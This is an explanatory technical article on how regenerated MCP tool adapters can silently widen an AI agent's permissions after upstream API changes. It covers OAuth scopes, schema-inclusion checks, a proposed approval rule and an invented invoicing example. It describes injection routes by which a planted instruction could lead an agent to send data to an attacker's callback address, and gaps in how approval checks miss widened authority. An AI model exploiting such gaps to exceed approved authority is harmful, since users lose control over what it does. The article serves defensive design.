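# Silent permission widening when agent adapters are regenerated after upstream API changes

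## What an agent adapter is and how it is regenerated

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the actions the model chooses. When the agent needs an outside service, such as a code host, a calendar or an invoicing system, it often uses an adapter, which is code that turns the model's request into a call to the service and returns the result. Developers can generate an adapter from a machine-readable description of the service and regenerate it when the service changes. The new version may give the agent operations, permissions or default settings that nobody approved. This is permission widening if it lets the agent cause effects that the earlier approval did not cover. The widening is silent if the new version goes into use without a fresh decision about it, either by a person or under a policy.

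### One request, from the model to the service and back

Other programs use a service's functions through its application programming interface, or API. The API that an adapter connects to is called the upstream API, and the company that runs the service can change it. Each operation in the API, such as creating an invoice or deleting a file, is an endpoint. Many APIs follow a style called REST, in which a program reaches an endpoint by sending an ordinary web request to a particular address. An API specification, usually in the OpenAPI format, lists the endpoints, their parameters, and the values each parameter accepts.

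*From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) shows a GitHub endpoint beside the tool that GitHub's official adapter offers for it. The endpoint searches for code repositories and takes a search text named `q`, a sort key from a fixed list (stars, forks and so on) and a sort direction. The tool, `search_repositories`, takes the same three arguments, with `q` renamed to `query`, and passes them straight to GitHub's API. Of the 116 official adapters in the paper's sample, 88.6% are wholly or partly built on a REST API.

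The GitHub adapter uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format for agents and adapters. MCP's word for an adapter is "server", and its word for the application that runs the agent is "client". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, defines the two messages that matter most here. With `tools/list` a client asks which tools the server offers, and the reply gives each tool's name, description and input schema, a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. With `tools/call` the client invokes one of them. A search for repositories about tide tables would run like this:

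1. The client sends `tools/list` and puts the tool definitions from the reply into the text that the model reads.
2. The user asks for the most popular repositories on the subject. The model writes a tool call: `search_repositories`, with `query` set to "tide tables" and `sort` set to "stars".
3. The client decides whether to let the call through, perhaps after asking the user, and sends it to the server as `tools/call`.
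4. The adapter checks the arguments, builds a web request to GitHub and attaches a credential.
5. GitHub checks the credential, runs the search and returns the data.
6. The adapter packs the data into a tool result, and the client hands that to the model.

The model and the client have access to the tool name, arguments and result, but not to the web request the adapter sends. The adapter can therefore contact a different address, add a parameter of its own or call two endpoints instead of one without any change to the MCP messages.

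### Tokens, scopes and what the user approves

The credential is often an access token, a string that a service accepts as proof of permission. OAuth is the standard way to issue one. The user signs in at an authorization server and agrees to a request, and the server then issues a token. The token has scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read` that limit what its holder may do.

An MCP connection can involve two such tokens, one that the client presents to the adapter and another that the adapter presents to the upstream API. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the adapter from passing the first token to the upstream API. The upstream service's own authorization server issues the second, so the scopes a user grants for access to the adapter need not match the scopes the adapter uses with the upstream API.

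Adapters that run on the user's own machine usually skip the first of these steps. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that a local adapter communicating over standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment, which in practice means a settings file or the launch command. The blog post *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (peteski22, 2025) collects official setup instructions from three vendors. Grafana's adapter takes a service account token, GitHub's takes a personal access token, and Stripe's takes a secret key typed into the launch command. The user supplies the credential once, and a later version of the adapter can then use everything the credential already permits without a consent page appearing.

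Where OAuth scopes do govern the connection, the server should respond to a call that needs a scope missing from the client's token with an error that names the missing scope. The client should then request authorization for the old and new scopes together. A changed default causes no error, so it doesn't trigger a new authorization request.

Users also approve tools in the client. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes how the server publishes a name, a description and an input schema, the user approves the tool, and from then on the agent calls it on the user's behalf. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that a person be able to deny any call and that the client show the arguments before sending them. Even a client that follows these recommendations shows only the arguments the model wrote, not the values that the adapter or the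 service will fill in.

### Why the adapter is trusted code

Language models can take instructions from any text they read, including text that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. One family of defences confines the agent to a fixed set of actions instead of trying to make the model resist every such text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version in which the model only chooses among predefined tool calls and never sees their results. In a looser version, the model commits in advance to the tools a task needs, and the surrounding software disables the rest.

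CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is an elaborate member of this family. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *CaMeLoT*. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and those records, and returns "allow" or "deny".

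A CaMeL policy can allow `create_invoice` for a known customer and deny it for an address taken from a stranger's email, but the adapter and the service behind it determine what the call does. If a new version of the adapter makes the same call do more, the policy function still receives the same inputs and returns the same answer.

In security engineering, code is "trusted" if a security guarantee depends on it working correctly, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other organisations, treats the model as untrusted and the enforcement machinery (the policy, the sandbox and the monitor that checks each action) as trusted. Tools are mostly untrusted too, except for any tool component that enforcement needs. An adapter with a credential is hard to exclude from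 that exception, because it alone determines which web requests go out under the user's authority when the agent calls a tool by name.

Through this route, the agent can therefore make only requests that the token permits and the adapter will send. These two limits may be nearly the same if the token is narrow. But if the token is broad, as a secret key for a whole account may be, only the adapter's code keeps the agent to three operations out of several hundred, and regenerating the adapter rewrites that limit.

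### Regeneration at build time, at server start and during a session

Regeneration means producing a new adapter version from a changed API specification. Either a deterministic program or a language model can do this. FastMCP, a software library that Mastouri and colleagues describe, translates each endpoint into one tool without filtering any out, so an endpoint the provider adds becomes a tool the next time the translation runs. ToolFactory, another system in their comparison, uses a language model to write wrappers from prose documentation. The choice matters for checking the result, because a deterministic program changes only what the new specification requires, while a language model may also rewrite parts of the adapter that the API change didn't affect.

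Build time offers the best chance to review a regenerated adapter. A developer runs the generator, which writes its output to a source file, and a colleague can read the differences before anyone publishes the new version. But that colleague works for the adapter's maker. The user who approved the old version receives the new one later as a software update and may not notice it. Ameur and colleagues point out that MCP servers are ordinary packages that ship new releases every few days. Stripe's launch command, as quoted by peteski22, gives a package name but no version number, so the release that runs depends on what the package manager has cached or fetches.

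A server can instead read the specification each time it starts and build its tools in memory, which may leave no file to review. A restart after a crash or a routine reboot can then bring in a month of upstream changes that the operator had no reason to expect. A person can review them only if someone has arranged for it, for instance by having the server save the new tool list and wait for a decision before it accepts calls.

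The third possibility is that the tools change while the agent is working. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a server's tool list to change over time, and a server can notify clients that have subscribed to such changes. The notification defined in the specification doesn't include what changed. The client responds by requesting the list again, and the specification's diagram of this exchange shows no approval step between that request and the updated tools. A person could intervene only at the client, while in the middle of another task.

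"Session" here loosely means the time during which a client keeps working with a server. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol removes formal sessions, according to the protocol's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request stands alone, and any copy of the server can answer it. Clients may also keep a tool list for as long as the server permits, which is five minutes (300,000 milliseconds) in the specification's example. A client can therefore hold an old list while a newer adapter answers its calls. During a gradual rollout, two consecutive calls could reach different versions of the adapter.

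### An invented example: two versions of an invoicing adapter

The following service and its adapter are invented. Version 1 offers the agent three tools: `list_invoices`, `get_invoice` and `create_invoice`. The adapter holds a token with two scopes, `invoices.read` and `invoices.create`. The definition of `create_invoice` contains this input schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
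    "customer": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "number" },
    "send_now": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
  },
  "required": ["customer", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last line makes the tool reject any argument the schema does not list. A user reads the three definitions, concludes the agent can look at invoices and draft new ones, and approves. Then the provider updates its API, and a generator produces version 2.

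| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | `list_invoices`, `get_invoice`, `create_invoice` | the same three and `refund_invoice` |
| Arguments of `create_invoice` | `customer`, `amount`, `send_now` | the same three and an optional `callback_url` |
| Default of `send_now` | false | true |
| Scopes | `invoices.read`, `invoices.create` | `invoices.read`, `invoices.write` (which also covers refunds) |
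| Effect of `get_invoice` | returns the invoice | returns the invoice, and the service emails the customer |

Engineers call such a change compatible because every old call remains valid. A test suite that replays earlier calls and checks that the service accepts them would pass. A compatible change can still widen permissions, because what a tool accepts is different from what it can do. The formal account of such changes relies on this difference.

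The refund tool is the easiest change to spot, since a new name appears in the list. Whether it needs a new approval depends on whether the user approved three tools or the adapter as a whole. The scope change allows the tool to issue refunds. If the provider shows a new consent page, the user sees `invoices.write` and has to know or guess that it includes refunds. If the provider converts existing permissions itself, the user sees no consent page.

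`callback_url` lets the agent choose a web address where the service will send updates about the invoice. The agent may never use it in normal operation, but a planted instruction could lead it to enter an attacker's address, in a call that version 1 would have rejected.

The change to `send_now` can alter what a call does without any attacker. Suppose the agent calls `create_invoice` with only a customer and an amount of 900, omitting `send_now`. Version 1 of the service stores a draft for someone to check, but version 2 sends the customer a bill. The effective value of `send_now`, meaning its value after the default is applied, has changed from false to true. A client that shows the user the arguments before each call would show the same prompt both times.

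That change can also happen before the adapter is regenerated. If version 1 of the adapter leaves missing arguments out of its web request, the service applies its own default, and the agent starts sending bills on the day of the API update. An adapter that writes `false` into the request keeps the old behaviour until it is regenerated.

Comparing the two tool lists would not reveal the change to `get_invoice`, because its name, description and schema are the same in both. Ameur and colleagues say that their method, which works from schemas, does not cover behaviour that changes while the schema stays the same. An adapter still on version 1 would trigger the same emails, so regeneration is not the cause here. If a user let the agent read invoices without confirmation, reasonably thinking that reading is harmless, and now asks it to go through forty overdue accounts, forty customers will receive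 emails.

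## Theory: why a compatible update can widen permissions

Desktop Commander is an adapter that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool took a command and a time limit and rejected every other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument, `shell`, which accepts any string and selects the program that interprets the command. Every call that worked before still works. Ameur and colleagues use this update to show that a compatibility check can miss a change in what an agent is able to do. A user's policy on which commands are safe may assume a particular interpreter, and that policy no longer determines what may run once the agent can choose the interpreter.

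### Two requirements that point in opposite directions

MCP describes a tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a notation for stating which JSON documents are acceptable. Each schema therefore defines a set of documents, which Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, call its valid set. Let V(old) be the set of calls that a tool's schema accepts before an update, and V(new) the set it accepts afterwards. The update is compatible if

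V(old) ⊆ V(new)

where ⊆ means "is a subset of". *Type Safety with JSON Subschema* (2019) states the same relation for any two schemas: s is a subschema of t if every document that conforms to s also conforms to t.

Let V be the set of calls a tool accepts. An update is backward compatible if the tool still accepts every call it accepted before, so V(old) ⊆ V(new). A person who has approved the tool needs the reverse, V(new) ⊆ V(old), which ensures that the agent gains no new calls. Both conditions hold only when the two sets are equal, so a compatible update that changes what a tool accepts must make it accept more.

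Providers promise callers only compatibility. GitHub's *API Versions* lists new operations, new optional parameters and new permitted values as additive changes, which GitHub adds to every API version it supports. A developer who keeps an adapter on the 2022 version of the API can therefore pick up new operations when regenerating it. A new validation rule on an existing parameter, which can only reduce what an agent may do, counts as a breaking change. GitHub promises advance notice of breaking changes but not of additive ones.

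Whether an update is compatible doesn't determine whether it widens permissions, so all four combinations are possible. The examples below start from version 1 of the invented `create_invoice` tool.

| | The agent gains no authority | The agent gains authority |
|---|---|---|
| Old calls still work | New optional argument `memo`, a text note that the user's client lists as harmless | New optional argument `callback_url`, an address to which the service sends data |
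| Some old calls fail | `amount` gets an upper limit of 10,000 | New required argument `account`, which selects whose invoices the call acts on |

A test suite that replays old calls can tell the rows of this table apart. An approval system needs to tell the columns apart.

### Effective values and arguments that carry authority

The condition V(new) ⊆ V(old) is too crude to serve as an approval rule because it treats `memo` and `callback_url` alike and ignores defaults. Ameur and colleagues replace it with a condition on the values that matter.

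They work with effective values, so an argument that the caller omits takes its declared default. If the schema declares no default, they write ⊥, meaning that the server decides the value. ⊥ differs from the empty string and from `null`, the JSON value for "nothing". The JSON Schema reference page *object* likewise treats a property set to `null` as different from a missing one. An argument that starts to accept `null` has therefore gained a value, and a service could interpret `"project": null` as "all projects".

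An argument is authority-bearing if its value can redefine the target of an action, send data to a destination, change the account the action runs under, or change how something executes. Search filters, page numbers and free text don't qualify. In the invoicing tool, `customer` and `callback_url` clearly do, and `send_now` arguably does, since it decides whether the service stores a draft or sends a bill. `amount` doesn't qualify because the criterion doesn't cover the size of an action, although someone approving an invoicing tool may care mainly about the amount.

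A dishonest server could give a destination an innocent name such as `note`, so the labels come from a list that the client keeps. Any argument missing from that list counts as authority-bearing. A client with no list treats every argument this way, which Ameur and colleagues call label-free mode. In that mode, a compatible update can pass without a question only if the old and new schemas accept exactly the same calls, as when a developer has only reworded an argument's description. Labels allow a harmless new argument like `memo` through, but a wrong label would also let a dangerous one through.

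A JSON Schema accepts fields it doesn't declare unless it sets `additionalProperties` to false. The example weather tool in the Model Context Protocol specification leaves this setting out, so its schema accepts any other field alongside a location. Ameur and colleagues call an object open if its schema accepts undeclared fields. They treat all of an object's undeclared fields as one extra argument, which always counts as authority-bearing. This argument can only be ⊥ on a closed object but can have any value on an open one.

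Approving an open schema therefore amounts to approving in advance any argument that the provider later gives a meaning. Suppose version 1 of `create_invoice` had been open. The agent could already have sent a `callback_url`, which the service would presumably have ignored. If version 2 then declared the argument and the service started acting on it, comparing the two definitions would show no widening, because the old schema already accepted every possible value of `callback_url`.

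With these pieces in place, let A(old) be the set of all combinations of effective values that the authority-bearing arguments can have in a call the old schema accepts. Mathematicians call this a projection of the valid set, because it keeps some arguments and drops the rest. An update is non-amplifying if

A(new) ⊆ A(old)

Desktop Commander's update fails this test because `shell` could only be ⊥ in the old version and can be any string in the new one.

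### Why checking arguments one by one can fail

Comparing each argument's values separately is easier than comparing sets of combinations, but it can give the wrong answer. Ameur and colleagues describe a schema that required at least one of two identifiers, `id` or `full_path`, and then stopped requiring either.

| `id` | `full_path` | Old schema | New schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| a value | a value | accepts | accepts |
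| a value | ⊥ | accepts | accepts |
| ⊥ | a value | accepts | accepts |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | rejects | accepts |

Both `id` and `full_path` could be omitted individually before the update, and they still can be. Neither accepts any new values, but the agent can now omit both in the same call, so the server determines what to act on. This is a serious change if the tool deletes projects.

The separate checks are enough if the old schema accepts every combination of individually acceptable values. This is the product condition. For two arguments, let A₁ and A₂ be the sets of effective values that each can have. Then

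A(new) ⊆ A₁(new) × A₂(new) ⊆ A₁(old) × A₂(old) = A(old)

where × means "all pairs". Any pair that the new schema accepts consists of values it accepts individually, which gives the containment on the left. The argument-by-argument check gives the one in the middle, and the product condition gives the equality on the right. Only the old schema has to meet the condition, because extra constraints in the new schema can only remove pairs.

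A program can test for this by looking for keywords that relate one argument to another, such as `anyOf`, `oneOf`, `if` and `not`. If the old schema has such a keyword above an authority-bearing argument, Ameur and colleagues treat the answer as unknown and have the client ask the user. This may happen more often because Model Context Protocol has accepted a change that lets input schemas use `anyOf`, `oneOf` and `allOf`. A developer who uses these keywords to write a more precise schema makes later updates harder to check automatically.

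### The rule, step by step

The client stores what the user approved: the server's identity, hashes of the input schema and the list of labels, all the arguments seen so far, and any policy on their effective values. When the server publishes a new definition of the tool, the client follows these steps.

1. If the server's launch command or reported name has changed, suspend the tool.
2. If the list of labels now marks a previously approved argument as harmless, suspend the tool.
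3. If the tool has lost a hint that it only reads data, or gained one that it may destroy data or reach outside systems, suspend it.
4. If the input schema is identical, keep the approval, even if the title or description has changed.
5. If the old schema fails the product condition, or contains a reference that the client can't resolve, suspend the tool.
6. Examine each argument that the list doesn't mark as harmless. Suspend the tool if the argument is new on a closed object, has become optional, newly accepts `null` or has a different default. Do the same if a required argument or one with a default has disappeared, if an object has become open, or if a newly declared argument accepts values that the old schema ruled out for undeclared fields.
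7. For each of these arguments, run a checker to confirm that its new values are a subset of its old ones. Suspend the tool on any answer except yes.
8. If everything passes, attach the approval to the new schema, add its arguments to the stored set and write a signed receipt.

A suspended tool waits for the user, who can approve the new version, tighten the policy or refuse. A later release can also end the suspension if it is non-amplifying compared with the schema the user approved.

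The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat a tool's hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Step 3 is consistent with that, because a hint can cause a question but can't prevent one. Step 4 is more permissive. The model reads the description, so an instruction planted there could change how the agent uses the tool. The rule relies on other defences to prevent this.

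The rule allows an update that narrows the schema, even if it breaks the agent's work, and attaches the approval to the narrower schema. If a provider adds an upper limit on `amount` in one release and removes it in the next, the client will ask the user about authority they had already granted. This is cautious, but it may puzzle the user.

### A long series of silent updates

Each compatible update may add very little, but the additions accumulate because each valid set contains the one before it. Nothing limits the total growth over twenty releases, even if none of them breaks anything.

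By contrast, if every update is non-amplifying, A(newest) is a subset of A(original), however many releases lie between them. This still holds when a policy applies, because the policy removes the same combinations of values from both sets. Ameur and colleagues conclude that authority stays within what was originally approved after any series of silent updates. The result holds only if the labels stay fixed, which is the reason for step 2.

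It also depends on how the definitions treat undeclared fields. A malicious provider could try to split a widening across two releases. The first opens the object to undeclared fields, and the second declares `callback_url`, which doesn't count as a widening because the object is already open. The client stops this at the first release because opening an object is itself an increase in authority, even if the list marks every declared argument as harmless.

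### What the proof covers and how hard inclusion is

Ameur and colleagues checked part of this theory in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their 117-line development covers the definition of non-amplification, the product condition and the result about chains of updates. It also includes a corollary about effects, which holds only if the server never does more than the authority-bearing values permit, an assumption they call fidelity.

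The Coq proof assumes a fixed set of arguments. Claims about effective values, undeclared fields and the growing set of stored arguments are supported by pen-and-paper reasoning and tests. The proof also assumes that the subset relation holds at each update. In practice, a separate checker must establish this, and Ameur and colleagues tested their checker but did not verify it.

They also write that schema inclusion, the question of whether one schema's valid set is a subset of another's, is undecidable in general, which would mean no program could answer every case correctly. But the source they cite, *Witness Generation for JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2022), describes inclusion as decidable and gives an algorithm for the whole language except `uniqueItems`, a keyword that forbids repeated entries in a list. *JSON* (2017), a theoretical paper on the format, had already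 placed the underlying problem in exponential time without that keyword and in doubly exponential time with it. Real schemas can still fall outside these methods. Attouche and colleagues could translate more than 97% of the distinct text patterns in their collection, and most of the others used look-ahead or look-behind, which make a match depend on the surrounding text.

The practical difficulty is therefore time. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the two existing approaches. A complete algorithm can in principle settle every case, but on several collections based on real schemas it reached a ten-minute limit in 13% to 90% of cases. A checker based on a small set of deduction rules is fast but sometimes can't decide. Ameur and colleagues use jsonsubschema, a checker of this second kind.

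Such deduction rules can fail to prove an inclusion that holds. Suppose one schema says that `currency` is either EUR or USD, and another accepts either an object whose `currency` is EUR or an object whose `currency` is USD. The two schemas accept the same calls, but the deduction rule can't prove that the second includes the first, because it requires a single alternative in the second to cover everything in the first, and neither does. Baazizi and colleagues present a complete algorithm that they prove to be as efficient as the deduction rules wherever those rules succeed, so this trade-off may become less severe.

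If the checker can't decide, the approval system asks the user an unnecessary question. A wrong "yes" is worse because it lets a widening through, and Ameur and colleagues found in tests that jsonsubschema sometimes gives one. The method that Attouche and colleagues describe tests inclusion by searching for a counterexample, so when an update fails the check, the client could also show the user an actual call that the new version accepts and the old one rejected.

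### The invoicing adapter and the changed default

Here are the effective values for both versions of `create_invoice`.

| Argument | Version 1 | Version 2 | New values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `customer` | any string | any string | no |
| `amount` | any number | any number | no |
| `send_now` | false, true | false, true | no |
| `callback_url` | ⊥ | ⊥ or any URL | yes |
| undeclared fields | none | none | no |

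The update is compatible, and `callback_url` alone is enough to make it amplifying. The rule as printed stops at the first argument that fails, so a client following it literally might ask about the callback address without mentioning the new default for `send_now`. It would be better for the client to collect all the reasons before prompting.

Now suppose the provider had changed only the default. The `default` keyword doesn't affect validation. JSON Schema's *Annotations* explains that validators don't use it to fill in missing values, although leaving a value out is typically equivalent to writing the default. The two schemas would accept the same calls, so V(old) would equal V(new).

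Comparing effective values takes the default into account but gives the same result. In version 1, a caller can set `send_now` to true or false, or omit it and get false. In version 2, omitting it gives true. Both versions allow the same two effective values, so the change is non-amplifying under the definition, even though Ameur and colleagues list "default changed" among the changes that amplify. Only the separate test in step 6 stops this update. The Coq proof covers the definition, so it gives no assurance about a default that flips between two permitted values.

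The definition does cover some changed defaults. If the provider removes a default, ⊥ becomes a possible value. If `currency` accepts only EUR and USD and its default changes to GBP, GBP becomes a new effective value. JSON Schema allows a default that doesn't satisfy its own schema.

The definition misses the change to `send_now` because it compares the values that calls can produce without tracking which call produces which value. A stricter condition would require every call that both versions accept to have the same effective values in both. A call that specifies only a customer and an amount of 900 violates this condition, because its `send_now` changes from false to true. Comparing the defaults directly, as in step 6, is a simple way to find such calls.

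The agent could already send a bill in version 1 by writing `true`, so it has arguably gained no authority, and a user who approved the tool unconditionally approved that too. But a user may have approved it on the condition that invoices remain drafts. A client that enforces this condition by checking the model's arguments for `send_now: true` won't find it and will allow the call. A client that applies the policy to effective values will determine from the new schema that the value is true, and refuse the call. By the result about chains, the second client protects the user even if the default flips in every release. A user with no explicit policy, who saw `"default": false` and expected drafts, is protected only by the test in step 6.

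Providers may not agree on whether changing a default is compatible. Google's *Backwards compatibility* classes it as breaking, because Google requires that existing code keep getting what most reasonable developers would expect. The rule applies only to fixed defaults, not to values the service computes. GitHub's lists of breaking and additive changes don't mention defaults.

Neither the definition nor the test in step 6 covers changes to defaults that the schema doesn't declare. When the argument is missing, its effective value is ⊥ both before and after the update, whatever the service does. A policy can refuse ⊥ for `send_now`. The model must then write true or false in every call, so the service never uses its hidden default.

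### A behaviour change behind an identical schema

In version 2 of the invoicing adapter, `get_invoice` triggers emails, but the tool's schema does not show this. The old and new valid sets are equal, and so are the sets of effective values, so the client reaches step 4 and keeps the approval.

A better schema checker wouldn't help, because any checker that receives only the two schemas gets the same input whether or not the service now sends emails. It could ask the user about every release, but it couldn't tell them which one changed the behaviour. The same applies to a broader OAuth scope on the adapter's token or a request to an additional endpoint, if the schema stays the same.

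The Coq proof's fidelity assumption has failed. The agent still cannot supply new values to `get_invoice`, but this no longer limits what the call does. A provider can also change a tool's behaviour while adding a stricter limit on an argument or rewording the description. A client that pins the whole definition would prompt the user, but only because something else in the definition had changed. A client following the rule that Ameur and colleagues propose would not prompt the user at all.

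## What studies and documentation of adapter generators show

Comparing two tool schemas can reveal only the changes that the generator wrote into them. Generators differ in how much of an API specification they carry over.

### From a specification to a set of tools

Mastouri and colleagues built a generator called AutoMCP. Its basic version reads the API specification and replaces every reference to a shared definition with the definition itself. For each authentication method in the specification, it adds a line to a settings file, where the developer later enters the credential, the only manual step. For each endpoint, it then collects the parameters, writes a function that sends the web request with the credential attached, derives an input schema and registers the result as a tool.

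This loop has no step for choosing endpoints. When the provider of the invented invoicing service adds refunds, the next run produces a `refund_invoice` tool, which works with the credential in the settings file if the service permits it. New optional parameters also enter the schemas, as do declared defaults if the generator copies whole parameter definitions. AutoMCP also takes the service's address from the first entry in the specification's server list. If the provider changes that entry, the regenerated adapter sends its requests and credential to the new address, while the tool names and schemas stay the same.

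Permissions can also widen less obviously through headers, the named fields that accompany a web request. According to the documentation of FastMCP, a library for building adapters, a developer can set a fixed header on the adapter's connection, such as one that selects company account 42. But if the specification declares that header as a parameter of an operation, the value in the agent's tool call overrides the fixed one. A provider who documents an existing header in the next specification can therefore let the agent choose the account, even though the API works as before.

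Generators can also lose constraints. Redpanda's *OpenAPI Managed MCP Server* documents a data-streaming company's hosted generator, which merges alternatives written with `oneOf` or `anyOf` into a single object whose properties are all optional. In the earlier example, the API schema required `id` or `full_path` and then stopped requiring either. This generator would make both arguments optional in the old and new tools, so the tool schemas would be identical. The new API accepts calls with neither identifier, which the old API rejected. A reviewer could find this change by comparing the API specifications but not the tool definitions.

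Every tool from Redpanda's generator also accepts two extra inputs, `extra_query` and `extra_headers`, that let the agent send query parameters and headers the specification doesn't declare. These help when the specification is incomplete and an agent might otherwise never get past the first page of a list. But if the provider adds a query parameter called `include_deleted`, the agent can also use it before anyone regenerates the adapter. The agent can't use these inputs to replace the configured credentials.

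Redpanda's generator guards against hidden defaults when it presents read endpoints as database tables, but not in its ordinary tools. In the tables, an optional query parameter with a default usually becomes a filter that every query must set. Otherwise the API would apply the default and return only part of the data without warning. A similar rule for `create_invoice` would have kept the new default of `send_now` from taking effect.

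### What people leave out of an adapter

In most of the official adapters that Mastouri and colleagues studied, developers had chosen to expose a small part of the API. The researchers matched the tools in 42 adapters to the operations in the OpenAPI specifications that the providers publish. The median adapter covers 19% of the available operations. Median coverage falls as APIs grow, from 68% for APIs with at most 25 operations to 6% for those with more than 300. Five of the 42 adapters expose every operation.

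Across all 42 APIs, the adapters offer about 19% of the operations that read data but under 7% of those that delete it. Coverage is even lower for operations that manage roles and permissions, averaging 4.5% per API. Mastouri and colleagues plausibly interpret this pattern as deliberate selection, but they examined code and did not ask developers for their reasons. Developers may also have left out many endpoints because models choose tools less accurately from long lists. The percentages are approximate because a language model matched most of the tools to API operations. On a sample that people had matched by hand, it found exactly the right operations for 78% of the tools.

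An agent can't call an endpoint through an adapter that has no tool for it. One-to-one generation removes this limit by making every API operation a tool. GitHub's official adapter has 51 tools, while the GitHub specification in AutoMCP's test set has 1,114 operations. When a later API release adds an endpoint, a handwritten adapter gains it only if someone writes a tool for it, whereas a one-to-one generator adds it unless someone intervenes.

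Mastouri and colleagues tried to automate the selection. Their study design lists 80 specifications and their results cover 77, with 8,890 operations in total. An optional filter in AutoMCP cuts the number of tools by 18% by removing six categories that developers usually omit: authentication, authorization, settings, user management, deprecated operations and deletions. A second step merges each tool that lists a collection with the tool that fetches one item from it, leaving 6,768 tools. Merging removes no endpoints, so the agent can still reach about 82% of the operations, compared with about 15% in the 42 official adapters.

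The filter removes an operation only if all its labels belong to the six categories. Deleting an invoice could count as both a deletion and inventory management, a category that includes invoices, so the filter would keep the delete tool. A language model assigns many of these labels from the tags in the specification, so a provider who retags an endpoint may change whether the filter removes it.

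Merging endpoints can also widen a tool. Suppose an API offers only `GET /invoices/{id}`, so the tool requires an identifier. If the provider later adds `GET /invoices`, AutoMCP merges the two and makes the identifier optional. An agent that could previously look up an invoice only if it knew the identifier can now list all invoices.

Of the 2,190 generated tools tested, 76% worked at first. Most failures came from faults in the specification that affected a whole API, especially missing or incorrect authentication details. An automated repair step raised the success rate to 94.2%. For Stripe, the payments company, it raised the number of working tools from 0 to all 151 sampled.

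The study doesn't discuss how this affects approval. A user might approve an adapter whose tools all fail because they send no valid credential. If the provider then corrects the authentication section of the specification, the next regeneration can make every tool work without changing any tool's name or arguments.

The repair step uses fixed rules to find mismatches between a specification and the provider's documentation, and a language model to write the corrections. Three of its 19 corrections were wrong. In two of those, the documentation gave no usable address for the service, and the model filled in the placeholder `https://api.example.com` instead of leaving the fault uncorrected. The repair program records its changes, so a developer could check any new address before entering a credential.

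Only about 4.5% of official adapters in the July 2025 catalogue that Mastouri and colleagues used were generated from an OpenAPI specification. The risk that regeneration will silently widen permissions therefore lies mainly with in-house adapters and with products that generate tools for their customers, neither of which the sample represents.

### What current products expose by default

Most products that document which endpoints become tools include the whole API by default. LiteLLM's *MCP from OpenAPI Specs* describes a gateway, a program that connects agents to many services, which loads every endpoint in a specification as a tool. The operator can supply the specification as a file or a web address, and can optionally list allowed and disallowed tools. Redpanda likewise makes one tool per operation unless the operator sets a filter by tag, name, path or method.

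FastMCP does the same. Before version 2.8.0, it turned GET requests into resources, MCP's term for data that a client can read, but its developers changed this because most clients support only tools. They recommend automatic conversion for prototypes but not for finished adapters because, they say, models perform better with a curated set of tools. Following this advice would help with permissions only as a side effect.

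Progress, a business software company, takes the opposite approach. To prevent accidental exposure of write operations, its MCP server leaves out POST, PUT and DELETE operations, which normally change data, until the developer adds a rule to enable them and restarts the server. The server applies the first rule that matches, so a rule enabling one operation has to come before the general exclusion. Progress explains this in a note, but its sample configuration has the rules in the wrong order. If a developer copied the sample, the write operation would stay off, which is a safe failure.

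Zilla, a gateway made by Aklivity, requires the operator to select operations. Aklivity's *OpenAPI Specs as Tools* explains that a rule can name one operation or select many by tag or by a pattern such as `search_*`. A bulk rule also selects any matching operation that the provider adds later. Zilla can also enforce the security requirements that a specification declares for individual operations. If a later specification omits such a requirement, only the check for the whole set of tools still applies. Mastouri and colleagues found this kind of omission in Notion's specification, which marked some operations as public although the service required a credential.

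Upgrading the generator can change the tools even when the specification stays the same. FastMCP (2026) lists several examples in its release notes. A November pre-release removed read-only properties from the tools' inputs, and an August one began copying example values into the schemas. Version 3.4.9, from October, blocks path arguments that contain `..`, which means "one level up" in a web address, and the notes list this as a security fix. Without it, an agent with a tool for one endpoint could presumably have used such an argument to send a request to another. A developer who wants to know why a tool changed therefore needs a record of both the generator's version and the specification's.

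Automatic updates keep an adapter from failing when its API changes. *HarnessAPI* (2026) describes a framework of the same name that generates both the web API and the agent's tools from the same code so that they can't get out of sync. But an outdated adapter also keeps agents from using the API's newest operations through it. When both interfaces come from the same code, an endpoint that a developer adds for ordinary customers can become available to agents in the same release.

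### How filters treat a new endpoint

Suppose the invoicing provider adds three endpoints. One issues a refund, one downloads the complete customer list, and one emails a payment reminder. The reminder endpoint uses GET, the web method meant for reading. The next regeneration treats them as follows:

| Filter | `POST /invoices/{id}/refund` | `GET /customers/export` | `GET /invoices/{id}/remind` |
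|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | becomes a tool | becomes a tool | becomes a tool |
| Denylist: no DELETE requests, nothing under `/admin/` | becomes a tool | becomes a tool | becomes a tool |
| Read methods only: GET | left out | becomes a tool | becomes a tool |
| Allowlist by pattern: anything under `/invoices/` | becomes a tool | left out | becomes a tool |
| Allowlist of exact operations: the three already approved | left out | left out | left out |

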